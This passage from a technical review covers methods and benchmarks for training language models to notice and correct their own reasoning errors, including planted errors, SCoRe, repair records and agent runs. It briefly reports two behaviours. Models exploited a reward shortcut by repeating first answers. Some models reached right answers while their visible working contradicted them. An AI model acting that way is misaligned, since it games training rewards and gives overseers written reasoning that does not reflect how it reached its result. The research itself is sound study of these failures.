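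Two versions of each model were trained on each task, one on only correct solutions and the other on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors at random positions. In one example, the correct step adds 9872 and 86380 to get 96252. The planted step gives 106252 and is followed by the line "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. A loss mask excluded the planted step from the training loss.

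Wu and colleagues wanted the planted errors to resemble real ones, so they inspected the mistakes of fine-tuned models and then wrote a program that makes six kinds of multiplication error, such as an extra carry or a changed digit. For Sudoku, half the planted errors were illegal moves and half were moves into cells that still had several possible numbers. When all the planted errors were illegal moves, the models did not learn to correct their mistakes.

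To check how well the multiplication errors matched real ones, they collected 100 faulty solutions from each model and ran the program 10,000 times at the point of each error. It reproduced the exact wrong step at least once for 95% of Qwen's errors, 99% of Gemma's and 96% of Llama's. They did not repeat this check for Sudoku.

In the main test, the model continues solutions that were cut off just after the first error. The *recognition rate* is the share of errors that the model flags in the next step. The *correction rate* is the share that it flags and then corrects in the step after that.

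| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |

The real errors came from the version of each model trained only on correct solutions, so they were not strictly the tested model's own. The test also did not count corrections made later in the solution. Neither limitation seems large enough to explain a fall from 94% to 8%.

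Training on planted errors raised accuracy by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it added about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma. Qwen's gain probably has little to do with correction, because the model recognised so few real errors. It may instead have learned more from the planted errors about which moves to avoid.

### Why covering the errors is not enough

The 95% to 99% coverage is a weaker result than it sounds, because an error that the program makes only once in 3,000 attempts has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000. But Wu and colleagues also measured how often the program made each error, and found that it wrote the exact wrong step more than 15% of the time for 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's. Qwen also kept much more of its ability to recognise multiplication errors than Gemma did, which fits the idea that a closer match helps,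 though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Even this close match applies only at steps where the model goes wrong, and the program plants errors at random steps. The Qwen version trained on correct solutions solved 92% of the multiplication problems, which take seven calculations each. That implies an error in about 1.2% of steps, so only about 1.2% of planted errors fall on a step that the model would have got wrong. If the program writes the model's own wrong result at 15% to 50% of those steps, only about one planted error in 170 to 550 is one that the model would have made.

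When a model can do a step correctly, it gives the right result a high probability and a planted wrong result a very low one, so it can do well in training on planted errors by flagging any improbable step. Its own errors lack this signal. Wu and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely token, so each token in a wrong step was the one to which the model gave the highest probability. If the model checks the step by recalculating, it will probably get the same wrong result and conclude that the step is correct. Wu and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, but it would explain why the models recognised planted errors so much better than their own.

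Correcting an error in a written solution differs from correcting a car that has drifted. The camera image shows the car's position, and the remedy is always to steer back to the lane. In a written solution, nothing marks the wrong step, and each error needs its own correction.

Models can fail to recognize errors even when they are shown a correct solution. Qiu and Agarwal took pairs of partial solutions from the same attempt, one ending before an error and one after it, and asked Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters whether each was correct so far. When also given a worked solution, the models flagged only 13% to 26% of the partial solutions that contained an error. Formatting caused part of this failure, because the scoring software could not read 3% to 21% of the responses and counted them as wrong.

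In a separate test, the same models continued from faulty prefixes and reached a valid solution 75% to 89% of the time when given the worked solution, compared with 49% to 66% without it. A model can therefore reach the right answer without identifying what went wrong. A builder who uses such continuations as corrections should check that they address the error.

### Repeating an error after flagging it

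A model that flags an error may still not fix it. In multiplication, Qwen flagged 78 of every 100 real errors but corrected only 40. In some of the 38 cases it flagged but didn't correct, it wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeated the same wrong step.

It is unclear how often models repeated the wrong step. Wu and colleagues report exact repetition in 25% of Qwen's failed corrections, which would be 15 of every 100 errors. But in their discussion, they write that models almost always repeat the wrong step when they flag it without correcting it, which would be nearly 38 of every 100. Sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 instead of always taking the most likely token made no significant difference for Qwen.

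A fixed phrase adds very little information, so the model repeats the calculation from almost the same context, and the wrong result can still be the most likely one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to calculate and to check as separate skills, without learning to use the check to change the calculation. A diagnosis adds more useful information, but only if the model can write a correct one.

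A simple cue works much better on planted errors. *Self-Correction Bench* tested 14 models and measured an average blind spot of 64.5% for errors planted in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89%.

Models may also repeat errors partly because they copy text already in their context. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters by planting a failed action, such as a call to a software tool, followed by an error message. Among four candidate actions, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% afterwards. The presence of the action's text in the context accounted for 83% of the overall effect, and telling the models not to repeat the action did not help.

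A follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), found a different pattern for actions that the model already favoured. It recorded failed moves in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. Moves that the models would never have chosen became more likely after the failure, and the models then played 22% of them. Moves that they already favoured became less likely, but they still repeated 38% of them. For a model's own errors, the main problem may be that the warning weakens the original preference without removing it. These models had not been trained to correct errors, and the effect varied a lot between them, so the percentages may not apply to models trained on repair records.

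Preference training could target repeated errors directly. In the repair pairs in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, the rejected step carries the error forward. A builder could add pairs in which both texts flag the error but the rejected one then repeats it.

### How collected corrections become outdated

Using the student's own errors removes part of the mismatch, but the student changes as it trains. Kumar and colleagues studied this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, again asking the model to attempt each MATH problem twice.

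"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" tested two forms of SFT. One used successful revisions, in which the model had turned its own wrong answer into a right one. The other paired wrong attempts with correct solutions to the same problems. The paper also tested each form with added examples in which both attempts were right. The table gives accuracy on 500 test problems, with the paper's RL method, SCoRe, in the last row.

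| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
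| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SFT on the pairs mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone, and the model fixed only slightly more wrong answers than before. Adding examples in which both answers were right stopped every change from right to wrong, but also every correction. Records that confirm correct work are useful, but too many can teach a model never to change anything.

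Kumar and colleagues then found that, over the course of SFT, the model trained on pairs became better at correcting first attempts collected from the original model but worse at correcting its own new attempts. SFT had changed how the model wrote, and presumably which errors it made, while the training data stayed the same.

Their programming results show the same mismatch. SFT on pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the models revised their own programs, the SFT model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points between attempts, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2 points.

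Kumar and colleagues call the other failure *behaviour collapse*. The model gives the best first answer it can and then changes little or nothing. After SFT, many second attempts were identical to the first. Training on the model's current errors does not prevent this, because copying a good first answer still produces a good second one. The nearest equivalent in mid-solution repair is flagging a step and then restating it.

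### SCoRe's two stages

Ordinary RL can also fail to teach self-correction. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model could earn the reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer.

SCoRe makes this shortcut less attractive in two stages:

1. **Learning to revise.** Only the second attempt earns a reward. A strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model has to improve its revisions.
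2. **Improving both attempts.** Each right answer earns 1 and each wrong answer 0. The second attempt also receives a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two answers.

At α = 10, for example, the second attempt receives a reward of 11 for changing a wrong answer to a right one, 1 for keeping a right answer, −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 if both answers are wrong.

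After SCoRe training, the model's second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than its first. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, compared with about 10% before training, so it still failed to correct about six out of seven. Much of the benefit came from changing far fewer right answers to wrong ones.

The gain between attempts fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. When RL trained the model on outdated first attempts instead of fresh ones, the gain was only 0.2 points, or one problem in 500.

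Later attempts to reproduce SCoRe had mixed results. *PAG* (2025) re-implemented it for open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that the two stages only partly prevented collapse. *PAG*'s own method has the model check its answer and revise selectively. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that SCoRe training became unstable on small models and the reward fell towards zero. A Qwen model that had already been through SFT did not collapse, which is another reason to do SFT before RL.

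In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested whether SCoRe also improves a model's judgement when someone disputes its answer. SCoRe raised first-answer accuracy by 2 points for Qwen3-8B and 6 points for Gemma 2 9B. But when another model argued against a right answer, Qwen kept that answer 50% of the time after SCoRe, compared with 53% before. Gemma's rate rose only from 25% to 32%.

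Their own RL method has the model argue against its answer, decide whether the objection is sound and answer again, and it rewards a correct decision. After this training, both models kept 89% of their right answers. But they also accepted fewer valid objections, with Qwen's rate falling from 84% to 58%. Judging someone else's argument is a different task from finding an unmarked error, but the result suggests that rewarding better answers doesn't automatically teach a model when to change them.

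### How far the argument reaches

Planted errors worked when Ye and colleagues pretrained models on artificial problems. Model size can't explain why Wu and colleagues got a different result, because their models were roughly ten times as large.

The amount of training may matter more than the training stage. The batch size and number of steps that Wu and colleagues report imply at most 41 million tokens per model, whereas Ye and colleagues used nearly a thousand times as many. On that scale, Ye and colleagues also succeeded with full fine-tuning.

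The errors in Ye and colleagues' problems were also easier to correct than errors in multiplication. When a model starts calculating a quantity too early, the text shows whether the values it needs are available, and the model only has to choose another quantity. In multiplication, it has to redo a calculation it has just got wrong.

The gains Yan and colleagues got from model-sampled errors don't contradict Wu and colleagues either. Those gains are in overall accuracy, which can improve because a model makes fewer errors, even if it doesn't get better at repairing them.

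Wu and colleagues conclude that SFT has to match the model's own errors closely or give the model much more information about how to try something different. They also argue that their results help explain why RL succeeds. But they didn't train a model on its own errors or run RL on these tasks, so they haven't shown that either would have worked. They tried prompting language models to write more realistic errors, but the models often announced the mistake or made an implausible one.

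Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, provide evidence that RL alone doesn't remove the mismatch between planted errors and a model's own. They placed wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in earlier turns of a conversation and used RL to train models to answer correctly anyway. Gemma 2 2B then averaged 46% on three reasoning tests with planted wrong answers, compared with 29% after ordinary RL. But the gains did not reliably carry over to repeated attempts in which the models had to recover from their own wrong answers. Nam and colleagues point out that a model that has answered wrongly may also lack the ability to solve the problem, which practice at ignoring wrong answers doesn't provide.

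### Fresh errors and RL

The most direct remedy is to collect new errors from the student after each round of training, as in DAgger. Older errors can still be useful alongside new ones. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues added first attempts from the original model during RL and found that this could help substantially when training data was limited.

*Learning from Your Own Mistakes* combines fresh repair records with RL. The model attempts each problem eight times. If at least two attempts succeed and at least four fail, the method pairs up to four failed attempts with successful ones. For each pair, the model copies the failed attempt up to and including the error, adds a short reflection and continues with correct reasoning.

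The method rewards the new solutions when they reach the right answer. It compares them only with one another, because they succeed more often than ordinary attempts and would make those attempts look worse if the two were compared. It also gives less weight to words the model would rarely have written.

The researchers compared this method with SFT on the same kind of record and with ordinary RL. All three started from the same prepared 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and ran for 200 steps.

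| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| SFT on repair records | 30.6% | 20.2% | 12.3% |
| Ordinary RL | 41.5% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| RL with repair records | 46.7% | 36.5% | 20.6% |

SFT on the model's own errors made it slightly worse, while RL using the same kind of record did better than ordinary RL. According to the researchers, RL can distinguish corrections that work from those that don't, whereas SFT imitates them all equally. The paper doesn't describe a loss mask, so SFT also trained the model to write its errors, which may explain some of the decline.

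A larger model judged whether attempted corrections succeeded on problems of intermediate difficulty. After longer training, 63% succeeded on AIME 2024 with repair records, compared with 52% with ordinary RL. The advantage was only 5 points on AIME 2025 and 3 on HMMT. The share of right answers that needed no correction rose more, by 14 to 22 points, so much of the benefit again came from making fewer errors.

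Without the initial 45,000-example SFT phase, RL with repair records produced lower scores than ordinary RL on AIME 2025 and HMMT. Kim and colleagues found a similar limit when they applied RL to models that reasoned poorly in Korean. The models did not learn to correct their errors in Korean, and their reasoning in the language improved little.

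## Testing whether the trained model really corrects itself

Training on correction data can raise a model's accuracy without teaching it to correct its own errors. The data adds examples, often on harder problems, and a stronger model may have written some of the text. The trained model may also learn from the flagged steps which mistakes to avoid.

A simple formula separates these effects. Suppose a model would solve a share *a* of problems if it never corrected itself. Its corrections turn a share *c* of the wrong solutions into right ones and a share *b* of the right solutions into wrong ones. Its final accuracy is then:

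*A* = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Training on Yan and colleagues' correction data raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on MATH from 30.6% to 33.1%. The trained model could have reached 33.1% by solving 30.6% of the problems before any corrections, then repairing 3.7% of its wrong solutions. It could also have started at 33.1% and corrected nothing, or started at 35%, spoiled a tenth of its right solutions and repaired 2.5% of its wrong ones. Yan and colleagues report no recognition or correction rates, so their results can't distinguish these cases. The puppy problem shows that their training can produce a repair, but not how often.

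A builder can estimate *a* by running the trained model on each problem twice, once normally and once with the flag phrases blocked. The difference in accuracy is roughly what the corrections contribute. The estimate is imperfect because the model may express doubt in other words, and blocking a phrase may disrupt the rest of the solution.

### What Yan and colleagues' controls rule out

The three controls (the same mix of problems, tree-search corrections and whole-solution corrections) rule out some other explanations for the gain on MATH. But Yan and colleagues compared all three with a version of their data that had no diagnoses. The controls therefore support a gain of about 1.4 points over the same mix of problems, not the 2.6 points over the original data. No control separates the effect of practice at correction from the effect of the extra explanations that a stronger model wrote.

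The 0.1-point advantage over whole-solution correction amounts to only five of the 5,000 MATH problems. If the gain came mainly from stopping errors before they spread, moving the correction to the end should have lowered accuracy by more than that. The advantage on GSM8K was larger, at 22 of 1,319 problems.

The results were less consistent on Mathematics, a set of school-style questions generated by a program. The table gives each model's accuracy.

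| Student | Ordinary solutions only | With corrections | With corrections and diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18.27% | 17.56% | 19.08% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.35% | 13.48% | 16.07% |
| Llama-3-70B | 29.08% | 28.48% | 34.17% |
| DeepSeekMath | 25.98% | 23.75% | 28.27% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 42.44% | 39.73% | 39.35% |
| Qwen2-Math-72B | 45.36% | 44.55% | 46.28% |

All six models did worse when trained on corrections without diagnoses than with no correction data. When the corrections included diagnoses, four models beat that baseline and two still fell below it. The training questions all derive from GSM8K and MATH, so these results suggest that part of the gain on those two tests comes from extra practice on similar material, since a general habit of catching mistakes should have helped on Mathematics too.

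### What to measure

Testing for self-correction requires several measures, because a model can do well on any one of them while correcting itself badly.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Recognition rate | Wrong steps that the model flags, as a share of all wrong steps |
| Correction rate | Wrong steps that the model flags and then fixes, as a share of all wrong steps |
| False alarm rate | Correct steps that the model flags, as a share of all correct steps |
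| Wrong-to-right rate | Wrong solutions that become right, as a share of those that were wrong before correction |
| Right-to-wrong rate | Right solutions that become wrong, as a share of those that were right before correction |
| Added length | Extra tokens per solution, compared with the same model when it doesn't correct itself |

The false alarm rate needs particular care because most steps are correct. Suppose a model writes 10,000 steps, of which 200 are wrong, and it flags half of the wrong ones. If it also flags 2% of the correct steps, it raises 196 false alarms alongside the 100 useful flags, so about two thirds of its flags fall on correct steps.

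Recognition rates are also hard to compare between models that make different errors. A model that has learned to avoid easy mistakes is left with harder ones, so its recognition rate can fall even as it improves. It is therefore best to test every model on the same set of wrong steps, and then separately on errors it has just made.

### First answers and later changes

Long reasoning often contains several candidate answers, so researchers can count the changes between them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark each line where a solution states an answer to the problem. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct. Kang and colleagues then examined 3,427 attempts from each of eight reasoning models.

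More than 90% of the passages between two answers left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer saved 30% of its tokens but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points.

They also tested whether training on examples of correction makes a model better at correcting itself. For each of about 6,000 problems, they collected two solutions by Qwen3-8B, one in which a wrong answer became right and one in which every candidate answer was right. They then fine-tuned two models on five mixtures, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the solutions contained a corrected answer.

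The share of corrective solutions in the training mixture made almost no difference. After a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got the next answer right 5.0% of the time when trained with no corrective solutions and 5.3% when trained with only corrective ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. Accuracy also showed no trend.

This is strong evidence that examples of changed answers won't help much, but weaker evidence about mid-solution repair. The measure starts at the first answer, so if a model fixes a bad step before then, the fix counts only as a better first answer. The solutions in the 0% mixture may contain many such repairs. For the same reason, the finding that more reflective training data mostly improves first answers doesn't show whether the model makes fewer errors or fixes more of them before answering. To find out, a builder has to check the steps before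 the first answer.

### More flags with lower accuracy

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* compares Self-Fix Step-DPO with LEMMA and S²R on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table also includes the untrained model.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | Wrong steps flagged | "Self-correction rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 86.2% | – | 37.0% |
| LEMMA | 48.5% | 83.3% | 49.9% | 45.3% |
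| S²R | 48.7% | 84.4% | 54.6% | 46.5% |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO | 51.0% | 86.7% | 33.2% | 28.8% |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO with explanations | 51.7% | 87.1% | 35.9% | 23.9% |

LEMMA and S²R flag about half of their wrong steps, compared with a third for Self-Fix Step-DPO, yet both score below the untrained model. The researchers suggest that SFT on corrections teaches a model to follow a template and correct too much. That is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring how often the models flag correct steps.

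The last column is hard to interpret because the paper uses the self-correction rate in two ways. It defines the rate as the share of solutions that are right, among those in which the model corrects itself. By that definition, LEMMA's corrections lead to right answers more often than Self-Fix Step-DPO's. But the discussion treats the rate as how often a model corrects itself, in which case Self-Fix Step-DPO's lower figures could mean that it corrects itself more selectively. The second reading fits the paper's argument better, but the two readings lead to opposite conclusions about which method corrects well.

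The comparison may also be unfair to S²R. The paper describes both rivals as SFT methods, but the full version of S²R adds RL. The 48.7% here is close to the MATH500 score that Ma and colleagues reported for this model before RL, so it seems to reflect S²R without its RL stage. LEMMA's drop could come from fine-tuning an instruction-following model on another model's writing, regardless of what that writing contains.

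Detecting flags automatically adds another uncertainty. The researchers identify corrections by searching for the 16 phrases from their own training data, 13 of which come from LEMMA. This search could miss corrections that a model words differently. A phrase search also counts "let me double-check" as a flag, even when the model then confirms the step.

### Starting the model from a wrong step

Giving every model the same faulty prefix removes differences in how often the models make mistakes. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, built a benchmark of this kind called LaBoR. They used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to write openings for 100 competition problems, ending each where the model wrote "Alternatively". They then narrowed down the 667 openings as follows:

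1. They had the 7B model answer immediately after each opening and discarded the openings that led to a right answer, which left 495.
2. They had the 7B model and a 14B relative continue reasoning from each opening and discarded it if either model recovered, which left 301.
3. They kept one opening per problem, which left 53.

The openings average 1,355 tokens, so a "first step" here is far longer than a step in a repair record.

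Liao and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models with and without the faulty opening. Seven lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, or about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing and solved 47.2%. Two models fine-tuned from the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved more problems than the original when starting from scratch, but the faulty opening lowered their scores by about 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original. Training can therefore improve ordinary accuracy more than recovery, though the difference between these losses is only about three problems.

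LaBoR doesn't establish that every opening contains an error. A sound but incomplete opening can also lead to a wrong answer if the model has to stop there, and the later filter may keep it just because the problem is hard. When an opening does contain an error, for most of the models tested that error was made by another model.

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues controlled the error more tightly. They took correct conclusions, removed the sentences that stated the final answer, and changed any remaining mention of that answer by 1 or 10. When the 7B model continued from the altered text, it reached the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% from the unaltered text, and wrote only 18% more tokens. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Nearly all the reasoning in the altered text was still correct, so the models mostly failed to notice that one number no longer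 fitted.

A score based on a ratio can hide how many errors remain. *Self-Correction Bench* calculates a model's blind spot by dividing its accuracy when the error is in its own answer by its accuracy when the same error is in a user's message, then subtracting the result from 1. The blind spot is therefore small when the two accuracies are close, even if both are low. On wrong solutions from PRM800K, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples reduced the blind spot from 89% to 21%, but the fine-tuned model still reached the right answer only 23% of the time when the error was in its own answer and 30% when it was in the user's message.

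These errors came from other models. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when those errors were presented as a user's. The models may lack the knowledge to fix the rest, in which case training them to check more often won't help.

### Keeping or removing the faulty reasoning

A model that has noticed a problem may still struggle to fix it because the faulty text remains in its context. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this with rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase through pictures and the arrangement of characters. They stopped two Qwen models at points where the model had a wrong candidate answer and had noticed a conflict with the clues. They then had the model continue with either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a short statement of the evidence and the conflict.

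Removing the earlier reasoning made the models much less likely to keep their wrong answer. The share of cases where they kept it fell from 56.7% to 25.0% for Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) and from 47.7% to 9.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases). But the share of right answers rose only from 10.0% to 18.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 11.4% to 15.9% for Qwen 3.8 Max, so most of the new answers were also wrong. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors in control cases where the model had been right.

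Deleting the faulty text stops a model from repeating a mistake but doesn't supply an idea the model lacks. This fits Yang and colleagues' results on hard Omni-MATH problems, where a clean prefix barely helped. A builder can test a model trained on repair records both with and without the wrong step. If it succeeds much more often without the step, it is probably repeating its mistake when the step is present. If it fails either way, it more likely lacks the ability to solve the problem, and more practice at flagging errors won't fix that.

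Guo and colleagues' wider results suggest that these difficulties persist in recent commercial models. Eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, corrected between 3% and 23% of their wrong initial answers, but also made up to 11% of their right ones wrong. After explicitly noticing a conflict, models failed to revise effectively in 33% to 67% of cases. These rates don't carry over directly to mathematics, because language models did much of the labelling and the tests used picture puzzles, which differ greatly from mathematical problems.

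### The cost of checking too much

The test should include correct prefixes, because a model that always flags an error would get a perfect recognition score if every prefix contained one. Experiments with the word "Wait" also show why correct prefixes are needed. In *Self-Correction Bench*, adding it after a planted error greatly reduced the blind spot. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted "Wait, let me double check" just before the final answer to every GSM8K problem. This lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 30.5 points, and "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully" lowered it by 36. Some of this loss may come from the interruption itself, since starting another numbered step lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

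Sun, Dong and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer would be wrong, and intervened only on the 12% of problems it flagged. Among those, adding a step corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions (29%) but spoiled 14 of the about 72 right ones (19%). The net gain of 12 problems raised accuracy by 0.9 points. Even with fairly good detection, most of the possible benefit disappeared because the model often failed to fix wrong answers or changed right ones.

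An example from the Self-Fix Step-DPO paper shows how repeated checking can lose a right answer. Each of 11 players must pass a ball to each of the others three times, which takes 11 × 10 × 3 = 330 passes. The LEMMA model first counts pairs of players and gets 165. It then checks this and reaches 330, but rejects that as inconsistent with its first answer and returns to 165. The S²R model also gets 165 and confirms it by repeating the same faulty reasoning. Someone counting reflective phrases would credit both models with checking their work.

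### Corrections that the text doesn't show

Models can also recover from an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the working of four reasoning models, which write their working in a separate block before the answer. In one case, the error led to a total of $20 at the end of the working, but the final answer was the correct $18.

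On GSM8K problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters gave the right answer after wrong working in 55% to 78% of cases, but corrected the error within the working in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the working in 43% of cases and reached the right answer without a visible correction in another 20%.

Phan and colleagues considered whether the models recovered silently because they had memorised the answers, or because they ignored the faulty working and solved the problem again. But the models also recovered silently on new, unpublished problems, and when the researchers hid the question and gave them only the faulty working. The researchers conclude that the models detect the error internally.

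Models recovered from natural errors much less often than from planted ones. At most 1.9% of all attempts contained a natural error and still reached the right answer. Most attempts contained no error, so the recovery rate among those with wrong working is more informative, and no model's rate exceeded about 11%. As in Wu and colleagues' training experiment, success with planted errors poorly predicted success with natural ones.

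Because models can recover silently, neither flags nor final answers are enough to measure self-correction. Counting flags would miss nearly all of the DeepSeek-R1 models' recoveries, while counting right answers would make their written working look sound. People who read the working to check the result would find a calculation that contradicts the answer.

Even when a model writes out a correction, its explanation may not match the fix. In the puppy problem, for example, the model wrote a plan and then did not follow it in the next line.

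A similar example comes from a model trained with Self-Fix Step-DPO. The problem is to find the largest possible value of a² + b² + c² + d² when four nonnegative numbers add up to 1. The model wrongly derives an upper bound of 1 from an inequality that gives a lower bound of 1/4. It then finds that four equal numbers give 1/4, labels that step incorrect and answers 1. This is the right answer, reached when one number is 1 and the others are 0, but the model never mentions this case. It therefore hasn't shown that 1 can be reached, and it has no valid argument for the upper bound.

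A test that looked only for a flag followed by a right result would count both examples as successful corrections. A builder can check whether the explanation matters by deleting it, or replacing it with one from another problem, and letting the model continue from the flag. If the same corrected step appears just as often, the model probably isn't using its explanation to find the fix.

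## The same construction for agents and for safety training

An agent's steps are actions, such as clicking a button or calling a software tool, and each action returns an observation. Errors are very common. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found at least one error in 79% of Qwen3-8B's runs on one test of multi-turn tool use and in 96% on another, and the agent often failed to recover. In safety training, the wrong step is a statement the model should not have made. In both cases, a builder can still keep the opening, branch at the error and train on what follows, but the error is harder to locate and undo.

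### Joining a failed run to a successful one

*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built repair records for agents without help from a stronger model. It used three text environments: WebShop (an online shop), ScienceWorld (school science tasks) and TextCraft (making items from Minecraft recipes). In all three, the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 only at the end, so its individual actions are not marked right or wrong.

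The procedure has five steps:

1. **Search.** The model proposes four possible actions at each point and tries out many runs of the same task, up to 20 actions deep.
2. **Pair.** The builder takes a failed run, with a reward below 0.2, and a successful run that begins with the same actions.
3. **Locate.** The model reads its failed run and judges each action. The builder cuts the run after the first action that the model recognises as wrong.
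4. **Join.** The builder adds one of ten handwritten remarks about having made a mistake, then the successful run from the point where the two runs parted.
5. **Train and repeat.** The model trains on these records and on successful runs, and the improved model starts again at step 1.

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search that picks the action with the highest value of *Q* + 0.25√(ln *N*ₚ / *N*). *Q* is the average reward after the action, *N* is how often the search has tried it, and *N*ₚ is how often the search has visited the point before it. After 20 visits to that point, the second term adds 0.31 for an action tried twice and 0.14 for one tried ten times, so the search keeps returning to actions it has rarely tried.

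A mask excludes the failed actions from the loss. Agent data has a weight of 0.2 in the loss, and general conversation has the remaining 0.8. The first round produced 19,500 repair records and 5,100 successful runs from 700 simulations. That is about 28 repair records per simulation, so many are probably near-duplicates. The reward required for a successful run was about 0.5 in the first round, because a weak model finds few perfect runs at the start, and rose to 0.7 in the second round and 1 in the third.

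Step 3 places the repair after the first error the model can detect, whereas the usual method looks for the first error of any kind. If the model can't detect what was wrong with its third action but can recognize that its eighth was pointless, the repair comes after the eighth, which is late but gives the model some chance of learning it. Before training, the first action the model flagged came about 8 to 12 actions into a failed run, and after two rounds it came about 3 to 5 actions in. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as better error detection, but they measured only the position of the flagged action, and a model that had begun to flag sound actions would show the same trend.

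To test recovery directly, they also collected the runs in which the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had scored zero, cut each at a random point and had the trained models continue from there. The table gives average scores across the three environments.

| Model | Whole tasks | Continuing a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama, untrained | 20.0 | – |
| Llama, preference pairs of good and bad runs (ETO) | 65.1 | 13.1 |
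| Llama, repair placed at the end of the failed run | 62.4 | 35.7 |
| Llama, Agent-R | 70.7 | 46.8 |

On whole tasks, Agent-R leads ETO by under 6 points, but it recovers from failed runs far more often. The contrast is clearest on TextCraft, where the untrained model failed 74 of the 100 test tasks. ETO solved 75 of the 100 when it began from the start, so it must have solved at least 49 of those 74, yet it recovered none of the failed runs. Agent-R recovered about 32. The recovery test allowed only 50 rounds instead of 100, and the random point at which a failed run was cut may fall before the error or after the task has become impossible. Still, this is much clearer evidence of learned recovery than most of the mathematical studies offer, because it measures recovery separately from success on tasks attempted from the start.

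Placing the repair early also seems to help agents more than it helped Yan and colleagues' mathematical models. One likely reason is that agents get stuck in loops. The untrained model and a model trained only on perfect runs often repeated the same few actions. Training on Agent-R's records made this much rarer.

### When an action has changed the world

Joining a failed run to a successful one can produce a sequence of events that could not happen, because the observations in the successful half come from the state where the two runs diverged, before any of the failed actions. This does no harm if the failed action changed nothing, such as trying to open a door that was already open. But if the agent walked into another room, the joined run may show it picking up an object it can no longer reach. Yuan and colleagues define the joined run as having the same reward as the successful one,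 and their main text doesn't describe replaying it to confirm this. Cutting the failed run early reduces the problem, since it leaves fewer failed actions to conflict with the successful half.

Some later methods at least produce real failures. *ReGRPO* (2026) provokes failures in tool calls, executes them, and records the tool's output. It then adds a written reflection and the action already known to be correct. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) starts from a successful run and corrupts one tool call. It adds a diagnosis drafted by a language model and edited by people, then restores the original call and leaves the rest of the run unchanged. Two annotators took 18 days to edit about 5,000 runs, or roughly 140 each per day.

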